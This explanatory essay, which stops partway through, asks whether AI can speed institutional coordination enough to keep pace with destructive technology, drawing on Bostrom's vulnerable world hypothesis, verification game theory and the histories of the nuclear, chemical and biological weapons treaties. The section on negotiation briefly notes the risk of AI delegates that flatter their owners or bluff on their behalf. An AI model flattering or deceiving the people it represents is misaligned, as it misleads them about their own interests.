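# Can AI improve institutional coordination fast enough to keep pace with destructive technology?

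## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Governments, regulators, treaty bodies and companies limit the harm of new technology largely by sharing warnings, agreeing on rules and holding one another to them. Coordination capacity is the ability of several actors to agree on a joint course of action and keep to it, within the time the problem allows. Destructive capability is the largest harm that an actor of a given size and budget can cause with available technology. If destructive capability grows faster than coordination capacity, institutions will face dangers they could have contained with more time or agreement.

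Artificial intelligence affects both destructive technology and institutional coordination. It speeds up research, including research that makes weapons cheaper or more destructive, and some researchers expect it to make bargaining, monitoring and settling disputes much faster too. It is an open question whether coordination can improve fast enough to match the growing danger, and much of the disagreement is about why coordination is slow.

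### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, and some have been grey, for mildly harmful ones and mixed blessings. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesizes that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, his hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that will very probably devastate civilization, unless civilization first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts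 longer than a decade, or anything worse.

Bostrom calls a world order like the present one the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts by small groups virtually impossible. Second, the world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, especially where states see vital security interests at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

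His main example is a counterfactual about nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. He asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and a ban on the ingredients would fail because glass and metal are everywhere. Millions of people would then be able to destroy a city, and some of them would do it.

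A world can be vulnerable in three ways besides easy destruction. Powerful states may face strong incentives to use a destructive technology, for example if whoever struck first with nuclear weapons could expect to survive unharmed. Very many people may each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe, as in a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. Or a technology may carry a hidden risk that nobody foresees. The American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 is a mild example of such a miscalculation, since it released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 6. Bostrom reserves this last category for accidents in which even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead, so better coordination would not prevent them.

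He derives two governance gaps from the other cases, one in preventive policing and one in global governance. Preventive policing is a state's capacity to stop any individual or small group within its borders from committing a gravely illegal act. Global governance is the capacity of states to solve problems they share, even when each has strong reasons to break an agreement or stay out of it. Filling the policing gap does not fill the global governance gap. A state with perfect surveillance could enforce any environmental rule it chose, but enough other states would still have to adopt the same rule.

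Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and thinks only that nobody should be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of the remedies, which include a surveillance state and a concentration of world power. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis" that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even under today's weak governance. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range, and he finds Bostrom's definition odd because it describes a civilization mostly by what it lacks. Another weakness is that the word "sufficiently" doesn't specify how much governance would be enough, so a world that survives a dangerous invention does not count against the hypothesis.

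The "unless" is the more useful part of the idea in practice. The same invention does different amounts of harm under different governance architectures, meaning the arrangements that determine who sees information, who may decide or veto, and who enforces. An architecture amplifies a technology when a given capability does more harm under it than under another architecture, and dampens the technology when the capability does less.

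### The mismatch in speed

A newer version of Bostrom's worry concerns how fast governance can change, rather than how much of it exists at a given level of technology. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, describes a "mismatch in timescale" between AI and political institutions. Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. He writes that in four years such models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Congress can take several years to act. Amodei worries that the policy responses now under way are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

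He thinks governments are partly right to be slow, because they hold grave powers and using them hastily is usually worse than delay. In 2023 and 2024, nobody knew exactly what form the risks of AI would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real danger. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary rules. He says that when requirements are fixed in a list, the ones that matter very little can end up taking 95 per cent of the effort. The company therefore campaigned first for laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, and only in 2026 for binding tests.

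Amodei has a stake in the matter, since the rules he proposes would bind his own firm and its competitors. His forecast of far more powerful systems within a year or two also depends on current trends continuing. Some branches of government can act faster than a legislature. The US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models the day after the essay came out, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

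*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the general problem through a thought experiment in which the technological and political events of the past century happened ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within a day would have been quite different and much riskier. If human thought had also sped up tenfold, only the dates would have changed. The problem arises when technology speeds up but human learning and institutional schedules do not. The paper compares this to a century of normal technical progress in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

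The tenfold figure is a forecast that assumes AI systems will become able to replace human researchers and that their total research effort will keep growing at roughly its current rate. By the paper's estimate, that rate is at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5 per cent for human effort. A smaller acceleration would cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

### What AI might add

Forethought also published the fullest case for hope, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). The paper starts from the fact that local incentives can keep a group from an outcome that would benefit all its members. Negotiators miss good deals when time is short, there are many parties, or they cannot speak openly. Other deals fail because nobody trusts the rest to comply, even though every decision-maker likes the terms.

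In April 2026 Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gave two reasons why AI could help. AI systems can process what a great many parties know and want at the same time, which makes complicated bargains manageable. And a secure enough system could serve as a trusted intermediary. A human inspector remembers what he saw inside a rival's laboratory, whereas an AI auditor could answer one agreed question about it and its operators could then delete the data. Forethought describes six coordination tools, meaning AI systems that help groups find agreements, bargain, settle disputes or check that promises are kept, and it attaches doubts to each:

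- Fast facilitation: an AI system interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, maps where they agree and differ, and revises a proposal until it has broad backing. Forethought thinks this fairly feasible, though it is unsure that current models can map any live discussion accurately.
- Automated negotiation: each party briefs an AI delegate, a system that represents it, and the delegates bargain through a neutral mediator able to hear secrets without leaking them. High-stakes use would need security that does not exist today, and nobody yet knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its owner's real interests instead of flattering him.
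- Arbitrarily easy arbitration: neutral AI adjudicators settle disputes quickly and cheaply, with appeal to humans. Current systems cope badly with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world, and courts would have to recognise the rulings.
- Background networking: AI helpers look for people who would gain from trading or working together and put them in touch. The helpers need sensitive data about what people want. Wide access to such data invites surveillance, full secrecy shelters criminal collusion, and Forethought does not know how best to strike the balance.
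- Structured transparency for democratic oversight: software compares an institution's internal records with its public claims and flags mismatches, without opening the records themselves to outsiders. An institution set on deception could doctor what it deposits, and continuous access would probably take new legislation.
- Confidential monitoring and verification: an AI auditor examines one party's secret data and reports to the other only on questions that both have agreed. The most valuable versions may need very high reliability, and Forethought offers no more than "low-confidence guesses" about early uses.

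Forethought acknowledges that coordination tools would also help cartels and coup plotters. It expects businesses to pay for cheaper negotiation and arbitration, so those uses should spread by themselves. Adoption will probably be slower in diplomacy and in coordination across whole societies. The tools may therefore arrive last where destructive technology makes them most necessary. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) concedes that even a society well equipped with such tools might find its challenges "insurmountable". 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that draws heavily on Forethought's work, is even more cautious. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* says that this is "not a mature area" and suggests that a few hundred more people might work in it for now.

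*Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI might improve the flow of information between people well before it reaches general intelligence. In a blunter objection, one reader replied that humans have tried very hard for a long time to solve coordination problems, so these will probably be "the last thing to be solved, or not at all".

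The comment relies on the track record of past attempts, which is more mixed than it implies. For instance, only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Bostrom attributes partly to treaties and efforts against proliferation. Past attempts also relied on human attention, which is scarce and expensive. But cheaper attention would help only where a shortage of it was the obstacle, so the objection is stronger the more other causes of failure mattered.

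### Why coordination fails when everyone would gain

Economists and political scientists have found several reasons why people fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Four matter most here, and more information processing helps much more with some than with others.

Transaction costs are the time and money that people spend on finding partners, bargaining, drafting terms and settling later disputes. They rise steeply with the number of parties. Two parties have one relationship to manage, while the 193 member states of the United Nations have 18,528 pairs between them. If the cost of reaching a deal exceeds what the deal is worth, nobody makes it. AI should help directly, because software can read, compare, draft and propose terms for many parties in parallel. Forethought adds that the prospect of expensive arbitration now prevents many deals that cheap adjudication would make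 possible.

Private information is a harder problem. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a house and a buyer would pay up to 80. Any price in between leaves both better off. But each can try to get a better price by bluffing, so the seller insists on 75, the buyer says 65 is the limit, and the sale falls through. Wars can begin in a similar way. According to 80,000 Hours, the political scientist James Fearon argued that when leaders fight instead of accepting a settlement that would be better for all of them, the cause is often trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments.

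A confidential mediator would partly solve this problem. Buyer and seller could each tell it the truth without fear that the other would learn it, and it could announce a deal at 70. Yet a buyer who expects the mediator to split the difference still has a reason to understate his limit. Forethought acknowledges "impossibility theorems" showing that a mediator cannot remove every incentive to lie without giving up many deals that would be good for both sides. A mediator could still be designed to make lying rarely worthwhile or hard to do well. Clever delegates could also bluff on their owners' behalf. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that bargaining between advanced AI systems might fail catastrophically even if developers had aligned each system.

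Even when nobody has secrets, two sides can't reach an agreement if they can't trust each other's promises. For example, suppose two rivals, A and B, can each either race ahead with a dangerous technology or show restraint. The table gives invented monthly payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. But A does better by racing whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 1 instead of 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, even if an AI system has explained the table perfectly to both of them.

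Verification can change this. It means checking, by means the other side accepts, that a party is keeping an agreement. Suppose the two rivals promise restraint for twelve months, and each will start racing as soon as it discovers the other cheating. A party that keeps its word earns 3 a month, or 36 over the year. A party that cheats from the first day and is caught after *k* months earns 4 a month until then and 1 a month afterward. Its total is 4*k* + (12 − *k*), which exceeds 36 only if *k* is greater than 8. Keeping the agreement therefore earns more if inspections expose cheating in less than eight months. AI monitoring could ease the problem by shortening *k*.

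Even when breaches can be detected, a party could profit by cheating in the last months of an agreement, so such agreements hold better when neither side expects a fixed end. Somebody must also be willing to punish a breach once it is detected. If a single breach gives one side a decisive and lasting advantage, as in Bostrom's scenario of a safe first strike, detecting it afterwards doesn't help the victim.

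Free riding occurs when everyone enjoys a benefit whether or not they contributed to it. Nielsen observes that many aspects of safety are roughly this kind of benefit, and that markets as they now work supply too little of them. Bostrom describes an extreme case, an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent may be enough to tempt half of humanity. Making people altruistic enough that it took 2 per cent would avert disaster only in the narrow band of cases where the saving falls between the old threshold and the new one.

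More information alone does little to reduce free riding, because a free rider may understand the situation completely. Software could make a tax or penalty easier to administer by measuring each participant's contribution. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies whose harms fall on others, and has wondered about an "AI danger tax". A legislature would still have to pass such a tax, and a tax across countries would need their governments to agree. Agreeing is itself a contribution, which each government would prefer to leave to the others.

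### Six steps and the slowest of them

The causes of failure explain why a joint response may never come. Its timing depends on six steps: noticing the problem, sharing the information, agreeing on a response, committing to it, checking compliance, and acting. In practice the steps overlap, and groups often go back to an earlier one.

Forethought's coordination tools mostly serve the middle of this sequence. Facilitation and negotiation tools help with agreement, and monitoring tools help with checking compliance. Forethought has a separate group of proposals for noticing, such as automated forecasting. The tools help least with acting. Arbitration software could release money from an escrow account, and the 2025 paper raises the possibility that very robust AI systems might enforce some provisions of a treaty, but shutting a plant, recalling a product or distributing a medicine requires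 people with authority and equipment.

The slowest step in a process, called the bottleneck, limits how much can be gained by speeding up the other steps. For example, a hypothetical health agency takes 100 days to respond to an outbreak: 10 to notice it, 20 to check the report, 40 to decide on a response and 30 to carry it out. If AI made noticing and checking ten times faster, the whole process would still take 73 days.

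| Stage | Before (days) | After (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | 1 |
| Checking the report | 20 | 2 |
| Deciding | 40 | 40 |
| Acting | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 73 |

Making two of the four stages ten times faster saves 27 days. Making them a thousand times faster would save just under three more, because deciding and acting take 70 days however fast the earlier stages become. In general, if a share *p* of the total time speeds up by a factor *s*, the new total is the old one multiplied by (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. With *p* at 0.3 and *s* at 10, this gives 0.73. Engineers use this formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a computer program speeds up when one part of it runs faster.

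Modest changes at the bottleneck can save more time. If the agency halved the time it takes to decide and act, and changed nothing else, it would finish in 65 days, sooner than it would with perfect detection. The example assumes that the stages happen in sequence and that the length of one doesn't affect the others. In practice, faster detection may slow decisions by sending more reports to the same few decision-makers, or speed them up, since a clear, early warning sometimes makes a decision easier.

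### What keeping pace means

An institution keeps pace with a single danger if it completes its response in the time available. The agency with AI needs 73 days, so it keeps pace with an outbreak that allows 80 days but not with a faster pathogen that allows 60. With only 60 days, its response would still take too long even if noticing and checking were instant.

Over a longer period, coordination capacity keeps pace with danger if its growth rate is at least as high, so that the ratio of danger to capacity does not rise. In a second illustration, again with invented figures, both start at 1, danger doubles every year, and capacity doubles every three years. After *t* years, danger is 2^*t* and capacity is 2^(*t*/3), so their ratio is 2^(2*t*/3). After three years, danger has grown eightfold and capacity twofold, so the ratio is 4. After six years, it is 16. Real growth comes in jumps, and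 nobody has a unit for measuring either quantity.

The example separates two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that AI will raise coordination capacity once, by making existing procedures more efficient. The other is that AI will make capacity grow faster year after year. If new tools quadrupled capacity at the end of the third year, the ratio would fall back to its starting value but would again be four times as large three years later, so the one-off gain would delay the ratio's rise by three years.

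Gaining even three years may be worthwhile. Forethought points out that when AI is advancing rapidly, a small delay or speed-up can change whether a dangerous capability or the protection against it arrives first. Bostrom recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones for much the same reason. He adds that this cannot solve a lasting vulnerability, in which protection remains much harder to develop than the means of destruction.

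## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: how treaty design changed the danger

Between 1968 and 1993, governments opened three treaties for signature, on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Nearly every state has joined all three, but the treaties give inspectors very different powers. Comparing them is therefore a small test of whether treaty design reduces or increases the danger from a technology.

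| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 1968 | 1993 | 1972 |
| In force | 1970 | 1997 | 1975 |
| Who may keep the weapons | Five states | Nobody | Nobody |
| Inspectorate | International Atomic Energy Agency | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | None |
| Main powers | Measure nuclear material, seal and film stores, visit plants | Watch destruction, inspect industry, visit any site at a member's request | Members may complain to the UN Security Council |
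| Record | Nine nuclear-armed states | 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons destroyed | No measured result, and a large secret Soviet programme |

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In March 1946 a committee under the American diplomat Dean Acheson proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and every plant able to make bomb material, mainly because this would make violations easier to detect. An inspector who finds a national enrichment plant has to work out what its owner intends to do with it, but if no nation may own such a plant, finding one is enough to prove a violation. The committee also wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would alert everyone else well before it had an arsenal.

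The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then discuss controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

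Either order required one side to trust the other for years. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to know whether Soviet scientists were building their own. This is the commitment problem from the previous section, and better mediation might have eased it by finding a more gradual exchange. But even setting aside whether anyone should hold such powers worldwide, a gradual exchange would have required a way to inspect a huge, closed country before satellites existed. Stalin had also ordered a crash bomb programme in 1945 and may not have wanted any deal.

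### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) set a more modest goal. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to build one and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power.

Much like financial auditors, inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements, and they use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which the IAEA sets at 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The IAEA assumes that a cheating state would also try to hide the removal, for example by falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummies, or borrowing material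 from another plant during an inspection.

Measurement error limits this method. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its instruments are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone would not reveal a thief who took small amounts over a long period, though cameras, seals and frequent visits reduce the problem.

A bigger weakness was that inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly. The agency began a reform in 1993, and in 1997 its members approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires states to disclose more and gives inspectors access to more places. Each state decides whether to accept the protocol.

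Inspection is also weakest in the countries that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusions for that year covered only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear powers, under voluntary agreements. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT, the conclusions covered only specified items and sites.

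North Korea is the ninth nuclear-armed state. Inspectors noticed its cheating in 1992, when their measurements did not match its account of its plutonium. Other governments negotiated, threatened and offered aid, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Detection came 14 years before the test, so a faster warning would probably have made little difference. Coordination failed at the last of its six steps, acting on what everyone knew.

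### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to every member, including the great powers. States must declare their stocks and destroy them in the presence of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectors stay at a destruction plant for as long as it operates. According to the OPCW, their monitoring includes closed-circuit television and the plant's own records.

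A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site on that state's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, whereas most international bodies need a majority or unanimity to act. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, so its deterrent effect is hard to judge. Governments probably held back in part because they feared that the other state would demand an inspection in return.

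The destruction of chemical weapons is easier to measure. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that the United States had destroyed the world's last declared chemical munition, which brought the verified total to 72,304.34 tonnes. The NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, says eight states had declared these stocks. The work took 26 years. According to Common Dreams' *Years Behind Schedule, US Destroys Last Chemical Weapons Stockpile*, the United States had first promised to finish by 2007 and then by 2012. Faster information would have saved little of that time, because the delays came mostly from building plants that could dismantle old munitions safely and from residents who objected to incinerators nearby.

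The Chemical Weapons Convention removed most of the danger from large, openly held arsenals, but less of it from governments willing to lie. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reported that 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals had left the country, well behind schedule. But the OPCW later blamed Syria for further chemical attacks, as NDTV noted in *Important Milestone*. Inspectors can confirm that a state has destroyed the weapons it declared, but proving that it kept none back is much harder.

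### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no body to inspect its members. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other four permanent members, had a veto.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation founded in 1973, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak but could not prove it, and they learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.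 President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

The design of the biological weapons treaty arguably increased the danger. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty's lack of checks let the Soviet Union build a large lead with little risk of exposure. It also left the United States with no way to prove that it had ended its programme. Soviet scientists heard from their superiors that the American programme was secretly continuing, which gave them a reason to carry on with their own.

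The convention's record elsewhere is better. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports from talks in Geneva, points out that biological weapons have not become widespread, though many people had feared they would, and gives the convention a major part of the credit. The convention may have discouraged governments that did not strongly want such weapons while failing to stop one that did.

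Members tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States refused to support the draft in 2001. Some specialists now think true verification may be impossible because the same equipment can make medicines and weapons, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*.

In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on verification. The group decides by consensus. When it met in August 2026, its chairman cited reports that AI had designed viruses unknown in nature and warned of a gap between what the technology can do and what governments can control. By the end of the month, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. That figure overstates their progress, because agreement on the parts lapses unless they agree on the whole. They have one more session, from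 7 to 11 December 2026.

CBW Events reports that several disputes at the August session went to small groups meeting in parallel, and that some delegations with only one person in the room could not follow them all. Delegates also spent time on the word "biannually" in an earlier text, which can mean twice a year or every two years. AI software could summarise parallel meetings and catch ambiguous words. It would not remove any country's veto in the harder disagreements, which are about whether any verification should be legally binding and whether countries may challenge export controls. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and the United States objected to several passages in August.

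### Why the speed of detection matters

The earlier twelve-month game between two rivals extends to agreements with no fixed end. In each period, a party gets *R* if both comply, *P* if both are arming, and *T*, the largest of the three, if it arms while the other still complies. Each party weights the next period by *d*, which is between 0 and 1, the one after that by *d*², and so on.

Complying forever is worth *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + …, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). Suppose instead that a party cheats from the start, its rival finds out after *k* periods, and both arm for good from then on. The cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth

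[*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *d*^*k* *P*]/(1 − *d*).

Complying is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *d*^*k* *P*, or, after rearranging,

*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The left side shrinks as detection slows. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right side is 0.5. Since 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh is 0.48, the agreement holds with a delay of six periods but not seven.

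If a more decisive weapon raises *T* to 9, the right side becomes 0.75, and the agreement survives a delay of only two periods. If *T* exceeds 21, even one period is too long. So as weapons become more decisive, inspections must get faster just to keep an existing agreement stable. Impatience also shortens the delay an agreement can survive. With the original payoffs, the limit falls from six periods to three if leaders weight the next period at 0.8 instead of 0.9.

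Real inspectors do not find cheating on a fixed date. If each period brings a chance *q* of exposing it, complying pays when

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*)/[*d*(*R* − *P*)].

This requires a chance of detection of about 11 per cent per period when *T* is 5, and 33 per cent when *T* is 9. For its statistical checks of nuclear accounts, the IAEA uses detection probabilities of 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). If the low probability applied to each period, it would be enough when *T* is 5 but not when *T* is 9.

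The agency also sets deadlines based on "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb if every other preparation were complete. The targets below apply to states where the agency has not ruled out hidden nuclear activity.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
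| The same materials in pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The allowed delay is shorter for material closer to a bomb, which matches the formula. But for pure metal, the detection target is at least three times the conversion time, so a well-prepared state could finish the parts before the agency was due to notice. The state would still have to assemble the weapon, and one bomb may not be a decisive advantage. Even so, faster detection would be most valuable for this material.

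The formula assumes that nobody makes mistakes. The IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5 per cent in its statistical tests. If every alarm ended cooperation for good, a 5 per cent rate per period would end an agreement between two honest parties after 20 periods on average. Inspectors therefore investigate a discrepancy before anyone punishes it, and this checking uses some of the time that faster detection saves.

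### AI in arms control monitoring

AI could shorten *k* most easily where inspectors already collect more data than they can study. The IAEA's cameras produce huge numbers of images, and the agency has been developing machine-learning software to pick out the ones that may show nuclear material being moved. This saves inspectors' time, but it speeds up detection only if the images arrive promptly. Some states let cameras send data to the agency remotely, while others make the agency wait until the next inspection, which limits how soon it can detect anything.

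Undeclared sites are a harder problem, and AI might contribute more there. Software can compare far more satellite images, trade records and scientific publications than any team of analysts could. Fluegel suggests scanning public information for signs of covert biological programmes, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* proposes AI data analysis as a partial substitute for the inspections that the biological convention lacks. Such software would have few confirmed secret programmes to learn from, and it would have to sort through so many legitimate laboratories that even a small error rate could produce more false leads than analysts could investigate.

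In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" for the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia called the idea brilliant. Fluegel reports that specialists disagreed about how useful AI would be, though none expected it to make up for the convention's lack of verification by itself. He saw more value in the political signal, because the United States had resisted verification for decades. By December 2025 the administration had not acted on the proposal.

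Even a simple inspection device is hard for both sides to trust. Governments do not want foreign inspectors to learn how their warheads work, so from 2007 Britain and Norway experimented with an "information barrier", a device that measures an object and shows only whether it passes as a warhead. The host must believe that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must believe that the host has not rigged it. Forethought's confidential AI auditor would apply the same idea to more complicated questions, but an AI system is much harder to take apart and check than a radiation counter. Proposals for verifying limits on AI development face the same difficulty.

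### The end of New START

The United States and Russia already had reliable ways to check each other's largest weapons but let them lapse. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year and count the warheads on a missile of their choice, which satellites cannot do.

The visits stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, objecting to inspections while the West was supporting Ukraine. It also stopped exchanging data on its forces, though it promised to respect the limits. The United States soon could not be certain whether Russia was keeping that promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites an official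 US finding that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's limits, without verification, for a year after the treaty ended. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had still not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time in more than fifty years, no agreement limits the two largest nuclear arsenals. Each side could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles within a few years, according to analysts quoted in *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* (Straight Arrow News).

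Within days of the expiry, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February, and the Americans planned to meet Chinese officials the next day (Fakti.bg, *Reuters*, 2026). The United States wants China in any new treaty. China refuses because it has far fewer warheads, although the Los Angeles Times reports that its arsenal has grown from 200 to more than 600 since 2020. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" because they would be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

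On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not mention a treaty. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made the same declaration in 1985. Two years later those two leaders agreed to abolish a whole class of missiles, so a vague statement can lead to an arms agreement.

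AI could probably speed up the expert work that Peskov described, for instance by drafting definitions or testing inspection rules for loopholes. It might also help three governments with unequal arsenals find terms they all prefer to an arms race. But it wouldn't make them decide to negotiate any sooner, and that decision was the bottleneck in this case.

### The false alarm of 1983

Speed can also make a danger worse. On 26 September 1983 computers at an early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to assess the report. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radar showed no missiles. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Investigators later concluded that the satellites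 had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

An American missile would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Leaders who expect to lose their missiles or their lives in a first strike have a reason to fire before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, known as launch on warning, makes a fast decision valuable even when the information is poor.

The information was bound to be poor because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and satellites detect 99 per cent of attacks but raise a false alarm on one day in a thousand. After an alarm, the probability of a real attack is still only about 1 per cent. If independent radars with the same accuracy confirm the alarm, the probability rises to about 91 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a second source is worth waiting for. Radar detects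 a missile later than a satellite does, so a leader who has to decide at once does so without most of the available evidence.

Under launch on warning, faster sensors help only if leaders use the extra minutes to check the warning. An AI system could compare satellite and radar data within seconds, but commanders might then believe they can safely decide sooner, or a rival might fear that they will. Missile submarines reduce the pressure to launch quickly because they can survive a first strike. A government that has them can wait to see whether the warheads are real, so a false alarm is much less dangerous.

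Historians disagree about how close the world came to war that night. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would probably have looked for confirmation from radar. But the safeguard that worked was Petrov's doubt about his equipment, and the treaties of the time played no part in that.

### Deterrence and luck as explanations

A sceptic could say that treaties deserve little credit for any of this. On this view, nuclear powers have avoided war because they fear retaliation, states give up only the weapons they don't want, and everything else was luck.

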